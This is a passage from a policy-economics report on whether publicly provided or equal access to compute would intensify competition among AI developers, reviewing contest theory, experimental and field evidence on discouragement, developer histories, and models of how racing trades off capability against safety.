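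Field evidence also casts some doubt on one-for-one replacement. In professional darts, throwing first is an advantage. Brox and Goller find that when the weaker player throws first, that player performs better and the stronger player does no worse. Under the model, the weaker player would use the advantage to try less hard. Darts players, however, save no money by easing off, while a developer that receives free compute can cancel an order for chips and keep the money. A developer with a fixed research budget might instead spend all of it and use the free compute as well, so even a small allotment would add to the total.

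### When the rivals meet repeatedly

The calculations so far treat the race as a single contest. If the rivals expect many rounds, they may hold back in one round to avoid an expensive contest in later ones. Boudreau and Shunda (2015), in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise*, study equal rivals who buy nothing as long as everyone else buys nothing. If one of them buys anything, they all return permanently to their usual spending.

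Under Amegashie's formula, a larger allotment (a) makes restraint easier. With two rivals and no allotment, each will keep to the understanding only if it values the next round at least 67% as much as the current one. With an allotment of 0.10 units each, that threshold falls to 31% (calculated from the formula). Breaking the understanding is less tempting because a rival that buys compute faces an opponent who already has some. The allotment also weakens the threat of a return to normal spending by making that return less harsh, but this effect is smaller.

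Less decisiveness (a lower r), by contrast, makes restraint harder, according to work by Shaffer and Shogren that uses the Tullock formula and is cited by Boudreau and Shunda. If r falls from 1 to 1/2, the required value of the next round rises from 67% to 80% (calculated). Under the Tullock formula, however low r is, a rival can still win for certain with a tiny purchase if its opponent buys nothing. A lower r also means that rivals would spend less if restraint broke down, so the threat of renewed spending deters them less.

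So an allotment may support mutual restraint even though it leaves total compute unchanged in a single round. This argument holds only if rivals expect to keep competing on similar terms, so it fails if the winner of one round gains a permanent lead. "Restraint" here also means buying no compute privately, which no frontier developer could do while serving customers.

### Conditions on use

The allotment calculations assume that each rival can use all of its free compute in the race, that equal allotments are equally useful to both, and that nobody can resell them.

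If users can use only half of their free compute to compete, an allotment of 0.10 units has the same effect as 0.05 units. Public clusters often have queues, time limits or chips that don't suit large training runs, so the useful amount may be well below what is advertised.

Equal hours on a cluster may also give rivals different amounts of usable compute. Suppose the laggard pays four times as much per usable unit because its engineers get only a quarter as much out of each machine. If each rival receives enough hours to give the leader 0.16 units, the laggard gets 0.04. These are the amounts they would have bought without the allotment, so private spending falls to zero while total compute and the odds stay the same. Free hours on a well-run cluster do level the contest when the laggard's higher cost comes from an export control or weak bargaining power rather than a gap in skill.

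If rivals could sell compute at the same price they pay for it, an allotment would be equivalent to cash. At k = 4, the laggard would keep 0.04 units and the leader 0.16, however much they received, and both would sell the rest to users outside the race. A large allotment therefore intensifies the race partly because resale is banned, though a government might want that ban for other reasons.

Restricting the allotment to academic work removes it from the contest formula. If the users are not contenders and cannot pass the compute to anyone who is, the leader still buys 0.16 units and the laggard 0.04. The restriction prevents a large allotment from speeding up the leader, but it also prevents a small one from saving contenders money. A discount for academic projects alone also leaves k unchanged, because contenders still pay the market price for the next unit they use in the race.

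Reserving compute for safety research does less to keep it out of the race if a contender receives it. In Gan's baseline, a developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research and 5% for safety research. Suppose a government gives this developer free compute equal to 5% of its own, for safety research only. The developer can do all its safety work on the public cluster and move its own 5% to capability research, increasing the compute for that research by a tenth. It would have met the condition without doing any more safety research than before.

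A larger restricted allotment adds safety research. If the free compute equals 20% of the developer's own, safety research quadruples, and at most 5% of the developer's own compute is freed for other uses. In Gan's calibration, quadrupling safety's share of compute makes safety knowledge grow 1.5 times as fast, because half of the original learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns. Increasing capability research by 10% speeds up progress by about 5% at a given level of capability.

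To prevent the shift, a government could require recipients to keep up the safety work they already do on their own machines. It would then have to check how they use both their private compute and the public cluster. A government that offered a discount on safety research would need the same check, because a developer could label ordinary training as safety work to get the lower price.

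## Whether competitors who are behind give up

The argument that equal access intensifies racing depends on the discouragement effect, in which the laggard and the leader both try less hard when they are unequal. Experiments and field studies fairly often find that laggards try less hard, but their findings about leaders are much less consistent. If only laggards do, equal access would bring more developers close to the frontier without making the frontier move faster.

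### Contests in the laboratory

March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, had 192 students in Munich play the Tullock contest with r = 1. In each of 30 rounds, two randomly matched students bought lottery tickets for a prize of 200 points, or 1,000 points in the last ten rounds. In half of the sessions, one student in each pair got two tickets per point and the other got one, which corresponds to a cost ratio of k = 2. In the later rounds, after the students had gained some experience, their average spending as a share of the prize was:

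| Player | Theory | Prize of 200 | Prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either player in an equal pair | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Weaker player in an unequal pair | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Stronger player in an unequal pair | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

In theory, both players in an unequal pair should spend 11% less than equal players do. The weaker players spent 10% less for the small prize and 27% less for the large one, although the 10% difference is statistically significant only after controlling for the students' characteristics. The stronger players also spent less, but by under 3% for both prizes. March and Sahm suggest that stronger players feel they deserve to win and spend more to avoid the disappointment of losing.

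If AI developers behaved like the students competing for the large prize, a discount that lowered k from 2 to 1 would raise total compute by 47%, close to the 50% that the theory predicts. But nearly all of the increase would come from the laggard. The leader would buy less than 1% more compute, while the theory predicts 12.5% more. This illustrative calculation assumes that equal rivals spend the same amount of money whatever price they both pay.

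The weaker players also became less discouraged with practice. In the rounds with the large prize, they spent an average of 155 points in the first three and 230 in the last three. Players in equal pairs spent 256 in those last three rounds. Developers make far fewer decisions of this kind, so they may behave more like the students did at the start.

A larger gap may make the leader ease off too. March and Sahm cite an experiment by Rockenbach and Waligora in which the stronger side spent about as much at a cost ratio of 2 as at 1, but both sides spent less at a ratio of 4. If this holds for AI, the leader would spend more when a subsidy brings a distant laggard within reach, but hardly any more when the subsidy closes the remaining gap. In another experiment, by Fonseca (2009), both sides held back at a ratio of only 2.33, but the subjects were competing for about 20 pence.

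*Heterogeneity in rent-seeking contests with multiple stages* (Hörtnagl-Pozzo, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2023) found almost the opposite of March and Sahm's result. Its 400 participants played in groups of four, with two semi-finals and a final, and in the unequal groups half of the players paid 2.5 times as much per ticket. In theory, each player should have spent about 49 units of the experimental currency in an unequal final, compared with 60 in an equal one (calculated from the paper's formula). Low-cost players did spend less in the final when they faced a high-cost opponent. High-cost players did not spend less against a low-cost opponent, and sometimes spent more than they did against each other. Total spending was therefore not necessarily lower in unequal groups. High-cost players may have kept spending because people particularly enjoy beating an opponent with an advantage.

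If leaders behave like the low-cost players in the second experiment, they will speed up when equal access lets a laggard catch up. If they behave like the stronger players in the first, their pace will change little, because they already go about as fast as they would against an equal. The format may explain part of the difference between the two results, because players in the second experiment had one budget for both stages and had to save some of it for the final.

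Helping the weaker side does not always raise total effort. *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (2016) reports an experiment with all-pay auctions in which the organiser broke ties in favour of the weaker bidder or capped everyone's bids. Both measures significantly reduced the discouragement effect. But Brox and Goller note that in the version Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech published in 2023, the stronger bidders also bid less aggressively, which offset the gains.

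People in experimental Tullock contests and all-pay auctions usually spend more than the theory predicts (Sheremeta 2013). In rank-order tournaments, where luck is added to each contestant's effort and the highest total wins, average effort is close to the prediction. Some subjects have paid to win a prize worth nothing. A founder who wants to be first for its own sake might similarly spend more than the theory predicts, whatever each rival pays for compute.

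Overspending makes the predicted amounts less reliable, but equal access could still change spending in the predicted direction. The leader's spending may rise less than predicted, however, if the leader is already overspending. March and Sahm's stronger players spent 17% more than the theory predicts for the large prize, while equal players spent only 4% more (calculated from their averages). The stronger players had therefore already made most of the increase in spending that levelling was predicted to cause.

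In an experiment by Gill and Prowse (2012), subjects who saw a rival work hard at a task then worked less hard themselves. Silipo (2005) studied a simplified patent race in which two subjects could cooperate. Pairs often cooperated when they started level, but less often when one had a head start. Among pairs that did not cooperate, laggards tended to give up. Equal access could therefore remove a reason for laggards to give up, but also make it easier for both sides to hold back together.

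### Darts, golf and programming

Professional athletes have more experience and more at stake than students. Brox and Goller studied 4,776 professional darts matches played between 2010 and 2020. Because the tournament draw was partly random, they could compare players whose opponents were closer to them in ability with players whose opponents were further away. They measured performance by the average score per three darts over the first nine darts of each leg, when players have few tactical choices.

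When the ratio of the two players' abilities was one standard deviation (about 5 percentage points) higher, the underdog scored about 0.75 points less and the favourite about 0.25 points more. Favourites scored about 102 on average and underdogs about 98. The favourites' improvement came in the first half of the match and was statistically significant only among higher-ranked players. The two players' average score fell slightly, but over the whole match the fall was too small to distinguish from zero.

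However, scores don't directly measure effort. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites may do worse in close matches because of nerves, or may try harder against weak opponents because losing to them would be embarrassing. If nerves explain the result, leaders in AI could still spend more when rivals catch up, because nerves can make a player throw badly but wouldn't stop a company from ordering chips.

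Favourites also scored lower when they expected a strong opponent in the next round. This fits tournament theory, in which winning a round is worth less if a harder one follows. By the same reasoning, a leading AI developer might invest less now if it expected public compute to produce strong competitors later, even if it would invest more once they arrived. This reasoning would not apply if winning now gave the developer a permanent lead.

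The best-known evidence that competitors who are behind give up comes from golf. *Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) compared how the same professionals played in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who dominated the sport at the time. When Woods took part, other golfers needed about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and about 0.8 more over the whole tournament. The effect was larger when Woods was playing especially well. A difference of 0.8 strokes is small compared with the roughly 280 strokes of a four-round tournament, but a single stroke can be worth a lot of prize money.

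Connolly and Rendleman re-examined the golf data and concluded that the evidence for this effect does not hold up under more careful statistical analysis. One difficulty is that Woods chose which tournaments to enter and preferred prestigious ones on hard courses. The golf result is therefore weaker evidence that trailing competitors give up than its fame suggests. It also doesn't show whether Woods himself tried less hard, which we would need to know to predict how a leader would respond to equal access.

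Programming contests are closer to AI development. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016) studied 2,775 contestants in 755 algorithm-writing contests whose organiser assigned contestants to groups at random. Most contestants did worse when their group had more competitors, but the most skilled did better. If AI works the same way, new contenders would discourage the developers in the middle and spur on the leaders. However, the study varied how many rivals each contestant faced, not how closely matched they were.

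### Competition between firms

Companies can respond over years, and they risk their own money. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studied the patents of 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994, and measured competition by how thin profit margins were in each industry. Innovation was highest at moderate levels of competition. It was also higher, and depended more strongly on competition, in industries whose firms used similarly advanced technology.

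Their explanation is that firms at the same technological level innovate to get ahead of each other, whereas a firm that is behind has little to gain from catching up if it would then face fierce competition. When competition is weak, level firms can share comfortable profits and have less reason to innovate. Equal access to compute would therefore intensify the AI race most if customers could switch easily between developers. The study does not test how leaders respond, because its model assumes that a firm already one step ahead does no further research. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data.

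Aghion and co-authors (2018) later tested the explanation in the laboratory. Stronger competition made subjects who were level with their rivals invest more, and it made those who were behind invest less, but only when the experiment was due to end soon. AI developers disagree about how long the race will last, and those that expect it to last for decades have more reason to keep going after they fall behind.

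Studies of single industries give more reason to doubt that firms give up when they fall behind. Lerner (1997) examined makers of computer disk drives between 1971 and 1988 and found that firms behind the leader were more likely to improve their drives than the leader was. Cockburn and Henderson (1994) examined whether ten drug companies raced each other in research. After accounting for scientific opportunities open to all of them, they found that one company's investment was only weakly related to its rivals'. The contest model predicts a stronger connection. But several companies can profit from different drugs for the same disease, so drug research may be less of a winner-take-all contest than AI.

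### Whether public money replaces private money

In the contest model with r = 1, a small allotment of public compute only replaces private spending. Public research funding, however, has often increased private spending. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, compared industries across rich countries and studied French firms. Because governments may fund industries that are about to grow anyway, it used changes in defence research budgets, which depend largely on military and political events.

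When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, privately funded research there rose by about 5% to 6% in the published estimates and 4.3% in an earlier version. Firms also hired more research staff, so the extra money did not just push up wages. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries, perhaps because foreign firms were responding to stronger competitors or building on new ideas.

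These results make it less likely that public compute would simply replace private spending. But free compute can replace a company's own spending more easily than most of what defence contracts pay for, because it does not come with extra work, as a contract to develop a new engine does. The terms of access could therefore affect private spending more than the size of the programme does.

For small companies, a grant can also make it easier to raise private money. Howell (2017) studied a US Department of Energy programme that ranks applicants and funds those above a cut-off. Companies just above and just below the cut-off were similar apart from the grant. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%, and helped most when the company was short of money. A larger second grant didn't have this benefit. The first grant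 apparently let companies show that their technology worked. A small allotment of compute could let an AI start-up do the same, and so help it raise money to buy more compute later.

### AI developers that stopped

Several well-funded start-ups gave up training frontier models in 2024. One of them, Inflection AI, had raised $1.3 billion the year before and was assembling a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips, which would have been among the largest at the time. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection then switched to selling AI services to businesses.

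In June, Amazon hired the chief executive of Adept, a start-up that built software agents, along with much of its team. Adept said it would have had to devote a lot of attention to fundraising to keep developing its own general models. In August, Google rehired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, which said it would rely more on other developers' models.

Adept is the clearest example of discouragement, because it named the cost of competing as a reason for giving up. Inflection had more compute than most of its rivals, but its free chatbot earned little, so it is a poor example of a developer that lacked compute.

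In the contest model, when a laggard drops out, the leader also faces less pressure. In these cases, though, the laggards' staff went to larger competitors. Inflection co-founder Mustafa Suleyman took charge of a new AI division at Microsoft, which released its own large model in August 2025. Adept's former staff formed the core of an Amazon laboratory that released an agent model in March 2025. This left fewer independent contenders, but similar work continued at companies with much more compute.

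### AI developers that continued

Other developers kept going with much less compute than the leaders. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with American export controls. At assumed rental prices, the run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed attempts. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said a few months earlier that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek was still releasing new models in 2026.

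Mistral, a French developer, trained its Mistral Large 3 model on about 3,000 H200 chips in 2025. It raised €1.7 billion that year, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and was still developing its own models in 2026. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, only began releasing language models in 2025. By September 2026 it claimed to have the strongest open model on one widely used index, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*.

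Open models as a group have also stayed close to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the best of them are about four months behind the best closed models. Many of their developers have less compute than the leading American companies, so having less compute evidently does not force a competitor to give up.

But a short lag is only indirect evidence of effort. Followers can use published methods, avoid approaches that others have found not to work, and train on the outputs of stronger models. A developer could therefore stay four months behind while spending much less than it would need to take the lead. A four-month lag also means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster.

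The developers that continued may also be pursuing different prizes. Mistral can sell to European governments and companies that do not want to depend on American suppliers. Xiaomi can use its models in its own products, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that could finance it without outside investors. If coming third in the frontier race is still profitable, the winner-take-all model overstates how much falling behind should discourage a developer.

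A competitor that is behind may spend heavily to catch up when compute is not its main problem, as Meta did in 2025. After its Llama 4 models disappointed users that April, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new AI laboratory and offered researchers very large pay packages. Meta could buy compute about as cheaply as anyone. Public compute directly addresses only the disadvantage of paying more for compute, which is separate from being behind.

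### How leaders react to rivals who catch up

Some direct evidence suggests that leading AI developers respond to close rivals. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new competition "invigorating" and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on several tests, press reports described an internal memo in which Altman declared a "code red" and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT.

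Both responses concern release dates and staff time. It is harder to show that leaders bought more compute because of a rival. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of data-centre investment more than two weeks before R1 appeared, and the large companies were also responding to rapidly growing customer demand. DeepSeek had also published many of its methods, which the leaders could use to get more from their own compute. Some of their later progress may have come from those methods rather than from extra effort.

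These cases suggest that AI leaders respond more to competition than March and Sahm's stronger players did. But the leaders reacted after a rival had come close to the frontier, and no public compute programme has yet brought a trailing competitor that far.

### What would isolate the effect of compute

We can't tell from these companies' histories what equal access to compute would do, because too much else differed between them. Inflection and DeepSeek, for example, had different owners, customers and costs, and operated under different laws. Teams that never started because chips were too expensive also leave no record, so looking only at known companies makes discouragement seem rarer than it is.

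The export controls that the United States imposed on China in October 2022 are an imperfect test of the theory. They raised the cost of compute for Chinese developers, so under the theory both Chinese and American developers should have eased off. Instead, spending rose sharply in both countries. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the controls were imposed, which greatly increased the expected prize for everyone. Chinese developers could also use stockpiled chips and rent compute abroad, so the controls may have raised their costs less than intended.

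Researchers could measure how laggards respond by copying Howell's design. Programmes such as NAIRR and Europe's AI factories already choose among applications. If these programmes published their scores, researchers could compare developers just above and just below the cut-off. They would need to know how much compute each developer then bought with its own money, what it paid per usable unit, and how much compute it used to train competing models. The data would have to cover commercial developers as well as academic projects.

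The leaders' response is harder to measure, because there is only one frontier race and all its leaders would face the same subsidy. Narrower markets offer more comparisons. Governments could open public compute to developers in one randomly chosen field, such as speech models, a year before developers in others, such as weather or protein models. If the leading companies in the first field bought more compute during that year than the leading companies in the other fields, this would be evidence that leaders speed up when laggards gain access. The test would require companies to disclose their compute purchases by field, which they do not do now.

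## Whether more effort makes the race more dangerous

Equal access to compute could make rivals try harder without making the race more dangerous. Developers use compute to test systems and correct their faults as well as to make them more capable, so doubling the compute in a race could lead to safer systems or more dangerous ones. A race can also become more dangerous without extra compute if developers move existing compute from safety work to capability research.

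### Cheaper compute for identical rivals

The model by Jensen and colleagues comes closest to the question of public compute, because a government in it can change the price that rivals pay. Each rival buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance: p = B·Xₚ^β

safety: s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

The symbols mean the following:

- Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of compute that the rival uses for performance and for safety.
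- p is the performance of its system. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance.
- s is the odds that its system does not cause a disaster. If s = 9, the odds are 9 to 1, so the system causes a disaster with probability 10%.
- A and B are productivity factors, which say how much safety or performance the rival gets from a given amount of compute.
- α and β are the returns to compute. At 0.5, four times as much compute gives twice as much safety or performance.
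- θ is the safety-performance trade-off. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster unless the rival does more safety work. At θ = 0, performance has no effect on safety.

θ can even be negative, if only safe systems perform well in the market. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were capable but unsafe.

The winner receives a prize worth 1 unless a disaster occurs, in which case nobody receives it and every rival loses d. In the main version of the model, each rival's system can cause a disaster, whoever wins, while in another version only the winner's system can.

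Suppose both rivals double their compute for performance and for safety. The extra safety work multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 2^α, but the higher performance divides them by 2^(θβ). The new odds are therefore

new odds = old odds × 2^(α − θβ)

If α and β are both 0.5 and the odds against a disaster start at 9 to 1, a given system has a 10% chance of causing one (illustrative calculation). At θ = 0.5, the odds improve to about 10.7 to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to 8.5%. At θ = 1.5, the odds worsen to about 7.6 to 1 and the chance rises to 11.7%. At θ = 1, the chance stays at 10%.

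In general, cheaper compute makes identical rivals safer only if θ is below α/β. The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the paper's formal claim and derivation agree with the version here.

Rivals also dampen the effect by changing how they divide their compute when the price falls. They put a larger share into performance when systems become safer and a smaller share when systems become more dangerous. In an illustrative calculation where each rival's loss from a disaster equals half the value of the prize, halving the price of compute moves the odds from 9:1 to about 10.1:1 at θ = 0.5 and 8.4:1 at θ = 1.5.

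Nobody has measured θ. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which would suggest that α and β are similar. If so, whether more effort makes the race more dangerous depends on whether θ is above or below 1. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off is probably more likely. But tests of harmlessness in the language models of 2021 and 2022 are weak evidence of how hard it would be to control a system more capable than the people testing it.

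### A discount for the laggard alone

Levelling changes the price for one rival only. To see what that does to danger, suppose the leader pays 1 for a unit of compute and the laggard pays 4, and either system can cause a disaster. As before, α and β are 0.5 and a disaster costs each rival half the value of the prize. For each value of θ, the productivity of safety work is set so that rivals paying equal prices would each reach odds of 9 to 1. Solving the model for these values gives the following results, which are illustrative and not published:

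| Trade-off | Laggard's price | Total compute | Chance that the leader's system causes a disaster | Chance that the laggard's system does | Chance of any disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (θ = 0.5) | 4 | 0.14 | 9.3% | 12.8% | 20.9% |
| Weak (θ = 0.5) | 1 | 0.24 | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Strong (θ = 1.5) | 4 | 0.10 | 8.9% | 9.0% | 17.1% |
| Strong (θ = 1.5) | 1 | 0.16 | 10% | 10% | 19% |

Levelling raises total compute by more than two thirds whether the trade-off is weak or strong, but the chance of disaster falls by about two percentage points in the weak case and rises by about two in the strong case.

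If the trade-off is weak, the discount lets the laggard afford more safety work, which expensive compute had prevented. The leader's system becomes slightly more dangerous because the leader now has a closer rival, but the laggard's improvement outweighs that. If the trade-off is strong, both rivals respond to the closer race by building more capable systems, and neither does enough extra safety work to offset the added danger.

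Jensen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for rivals who differ in skill. In their example, one rival gets twice as much performance as the other from the same compute, and a government can halve the price for either one. If either system can cause a disaster and θ is low, subsidising the less productive rival is safer, because a wider gap would push that rival to neglect safety. If θ is high enough, subsidising the more productive rival is safer, because it can then compete less on performance. At the highest values of θ they consider, subsidising neither is best.

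If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, helping the more productive rival is better whenever θ is above −1, which covers almost every plausible case. The argument that levelling improves safety therefore depends on laggards being dangerous even when they lose.

A very large subsidy for one rival works differently. As that rival's price for compute approaches zero, so does the chance of disaster in the model. The other rival can no longer compete, so the favoured one has little need to hurry, and it has plenty of cheap compute for safety. This result assumes that a disaster would leave the rivals worse off, and it would fail if the favoured developer wanted better performance for its own sake. The policy is also close to the opposite of equal access, because the government would be creating a near-monopoly, and the subsidy would have to be large enough to stop the other rival from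 competing. Jensen's own summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, warns that a small advantage can be especially bad for safety, because the laggard may try to catch up by giving up safety for performance.

The model gives only qualified support for helping whichever developer takes safety most seriously, which governments might prefer to do. Suppose only the winner can cause a disaster. If one rival thinks safety is hard to achieve and the other thinks it is trivially easy, subsidising the more worried rival is better. If their beliefs differ only moderately, doing so can be worse, because the less worried rival responds to the stronger competitor by cutting corners. The result often reverses when the rivals differ instead in how much they expect to lose from a disaster. The rival with more to lose will not cut corners much even when it is behind, so subsidising its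 careless competitor may do more good by taking pressure off that competitor.

According to the summary, changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. A public compute programme could easily set this condition, since it already has to decide who gets access. If compute is instead reserved for safety work, a developer can shift its own compute to capability research. Auditing the finished system would partly avoid this problem.

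Jensen and colleagues reached all these results numerically. They solved the model for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held every time, so exceptions may exist between the points they tested. The model also has a fixed set of rivals, so it does not capture how public compute could affect danger by bringing in a new contender or keeping one from quitting.

### How a lead can protect everyone

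In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The model leaves out purchases of compute. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance wins. The probability that the winner's system avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level, so a winner at 0.5 has an even chance of avoiding it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* notes that a disaster in this model destroys all the value of the technology.

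Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a draft that extends the model, give the solution for two teams that know each other's capabilities. If Δ is the gap between their capabilities and e is their enmity, the number between 0 and 1 that says how bad a rival's victory is:

leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

laggard's safety = (1 − e)·Δ / e

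With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard chooses 0.1 (illustrative calculation). If the leader wins and there is no disaster, the laggard gets a fifth of what its own victory would be worth, so its expected payoff from losing is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. It would therefore cut its own safety to 0.1 to win, but no further. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it still beats a laggard that has cut its safety to 0.1.

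The leader in effect uses its lead to be safer. If public compute for the laggard halves the gap to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. If the teams become equal, disaster is certain. Neither team has spent more on the race, so all the added danger comes from reduced safety. Giving both teams the same boost in capability would leave the gap, and therefore the danger, unchanged.

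This is the clearest theoretical case that making rivals more equal is dangerous, but it assumes that even the smallest lead in performance decides the race and that each rival chooses only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can observe and respond to each other over time, the firms that can pause together are the evenly matched ones.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that are learning about a technology. In each period, a state can wait or deploy some version of the technology. A more capable version is more likely to win the race but, unless the state has fully mastered the technology, also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that knows more can deploy a given version more safely. Each state advances with a certain probability in every period, so the laggard may catch up by luck.

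In this model, a close race can be safer or more dangerous than one with a clear leader. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, the laggard waits. Danger then rises if the laggard catches up, because it starts to deploy risky versions too. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys risky versions while it is behind, and danger falls if it catches up.

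To illustrate the role of enmity, Stafford and colleagues use the example of the United States developing a new weapon. The United Kingdom would be unlikely to give up safety to match it, whereas Russia might. Levelling access to compute would therefore reduce danger most when it helped a capable and hostile rival, which is the kind of country a government is least willing to help. Giving compute to a friendly country that is some way behind could add danger, because that country might otherwise have been content to wait.

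The benefit of catching up, however, depends on what the laggard gains. In the model, knowledge makes a state both more capable and better at avoiding disaster. Stafford and colleagues suggest that access to powerful hardware has similar effects, but a developer cannot learn how its system might fail from chips alone. A laggard that received compute without safety knowledge would gain only part of what makes catching up beneficial in the model.

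Making the technology safer can also backfire. In one of their numerical examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most capable version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above that, the laggard can be willing to wait, and above 20% the leader can hold back too. Safety research that lowered the risk of an attempt from just above 20% to just below 17% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. These thresholds assume that the states settle on the safest behaviour consistent with their interests.

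A leader can also use its lead to bargain. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* examines pacts in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard in return stays out of one kind of technology. When a lead is very valuable, such pacts can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap between the two. According to Jensen and colleagues' account of this work, the leader has a reason to offer the deal only if the laggard is not too close behind. Unconditional access to compute would give away part of what the leader could have traded for the laggard's restraint.

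### Luck and knowledge of rivals

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result is weaker when luck affects who wins. Emery and colleagues give a team whose performance is k a chance of winning proportional to e^(mk), where e is the base of natural logarithms and m is the decisiveness of the race. A team with a lead of 0.2 in performance wins about 73% of the time at m = 5 and 83% at m = 8 (illustrative calculation). As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's.

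In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the published version of this research, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) conclude that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When a small lead in performance is worth more, competitors are more tempted to neglect safety to get one. In the Tullock contest, a fall in decisiveness could encourage a discouraged laggard to spend more, but it does not have the same drawback here. The laggard wins more often, and laggards take more risks, but both sides have less to gain from neglecting safety, and in most cases this matters more.

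Whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities also depends on how decisive the race is. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less and work more safely, while those who learn that they are close cut corners to get ahead. Armstrong and co-authors had found that openness could make a very rivalrous race more dangerous. In the 2022 draft's example with an enmity of 0.9, openness does so only if decisiveness (m) is above about 6. In less decisive races, openness is safer than secrecy.

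But this comparison averages over teams whose capabilities are drawn at random, so many pairs are far apart. Equal access would make close pairs more common. In another example in the draft, where one team's capability is fixed at 0.5 and both teams know each other's capabilities, the winner is least safe when the other team's capability is also 0.5. A programme that brought rivals closer in capability and also published what its users were training could therefore lose much of the benefit of openness, because it would more often reveal to rivals that they are evenly matched.

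Emery and colleagues also vary how much the loser's safety matters by making overall safety a weighted average of the two teams' choices. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight increases, because the loser tends to be the less capable team, which takes less care over safety, and because each team is tempted to rely on the other's safety work. They expect the loser's safety to matter more if AI improves gradually, since the teams that are behind would then have powerful systems too.

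Public compute could change this weight. A small university model cannot cause a global disaster even if its developers are careless, but a laggard with a frontier-sized cluster might be able to. In Jensen and colleagues' model, if a laggard is dangerous even when it loses, that is a reason to help it develop AI more safely. But if the laggard is dangerous because of public compute, then public compute creates some of the risk that this help is meant to reduce.

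### More developers or better-equipped ones

The effect of public compute also depends on whether it divides the existing stock among more developers or adds to what a few already have. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms, which they call fragmentation, leads firms to shift resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in disaster. This is another way for danger to rise without more compute.

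The effect of adding resources depends on how many firms are competing. Above a critical number, each firm races even though achieving AGI would, on average, leave it worse off. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author of the research, explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. When there are fewer firms, giving each more resources can make the outcome safer, because the firms can then work on safety as well as new capabilities. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

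That advice nearly reverses the usual argument for public compute, which is that it lets more organisations take part. During a chip shortage, some of the compute given to newcomers is also compute that existing developers would otherwise have bought, which is close to fragmentation. But the result concerns firms competing to build AGI, so it does not apply to small allotments for academic research.

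Economists do not agree that more competitors always mean more danger. Gan also finds that risk rises with the number of developers in his calibrated cases. But Polborn (2025) finds the opposite in *Competitively Irresponsible*. In Polborn's model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make the players less reckless. All players also choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines whether a given level can last. If AI development works this way, making the other rivals more equal would do little for safety as long as one reckless developer remained.

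### An experiment on falling behind

Most evidence on safety in a race comes from theory, but Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, reports an experiment with people. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

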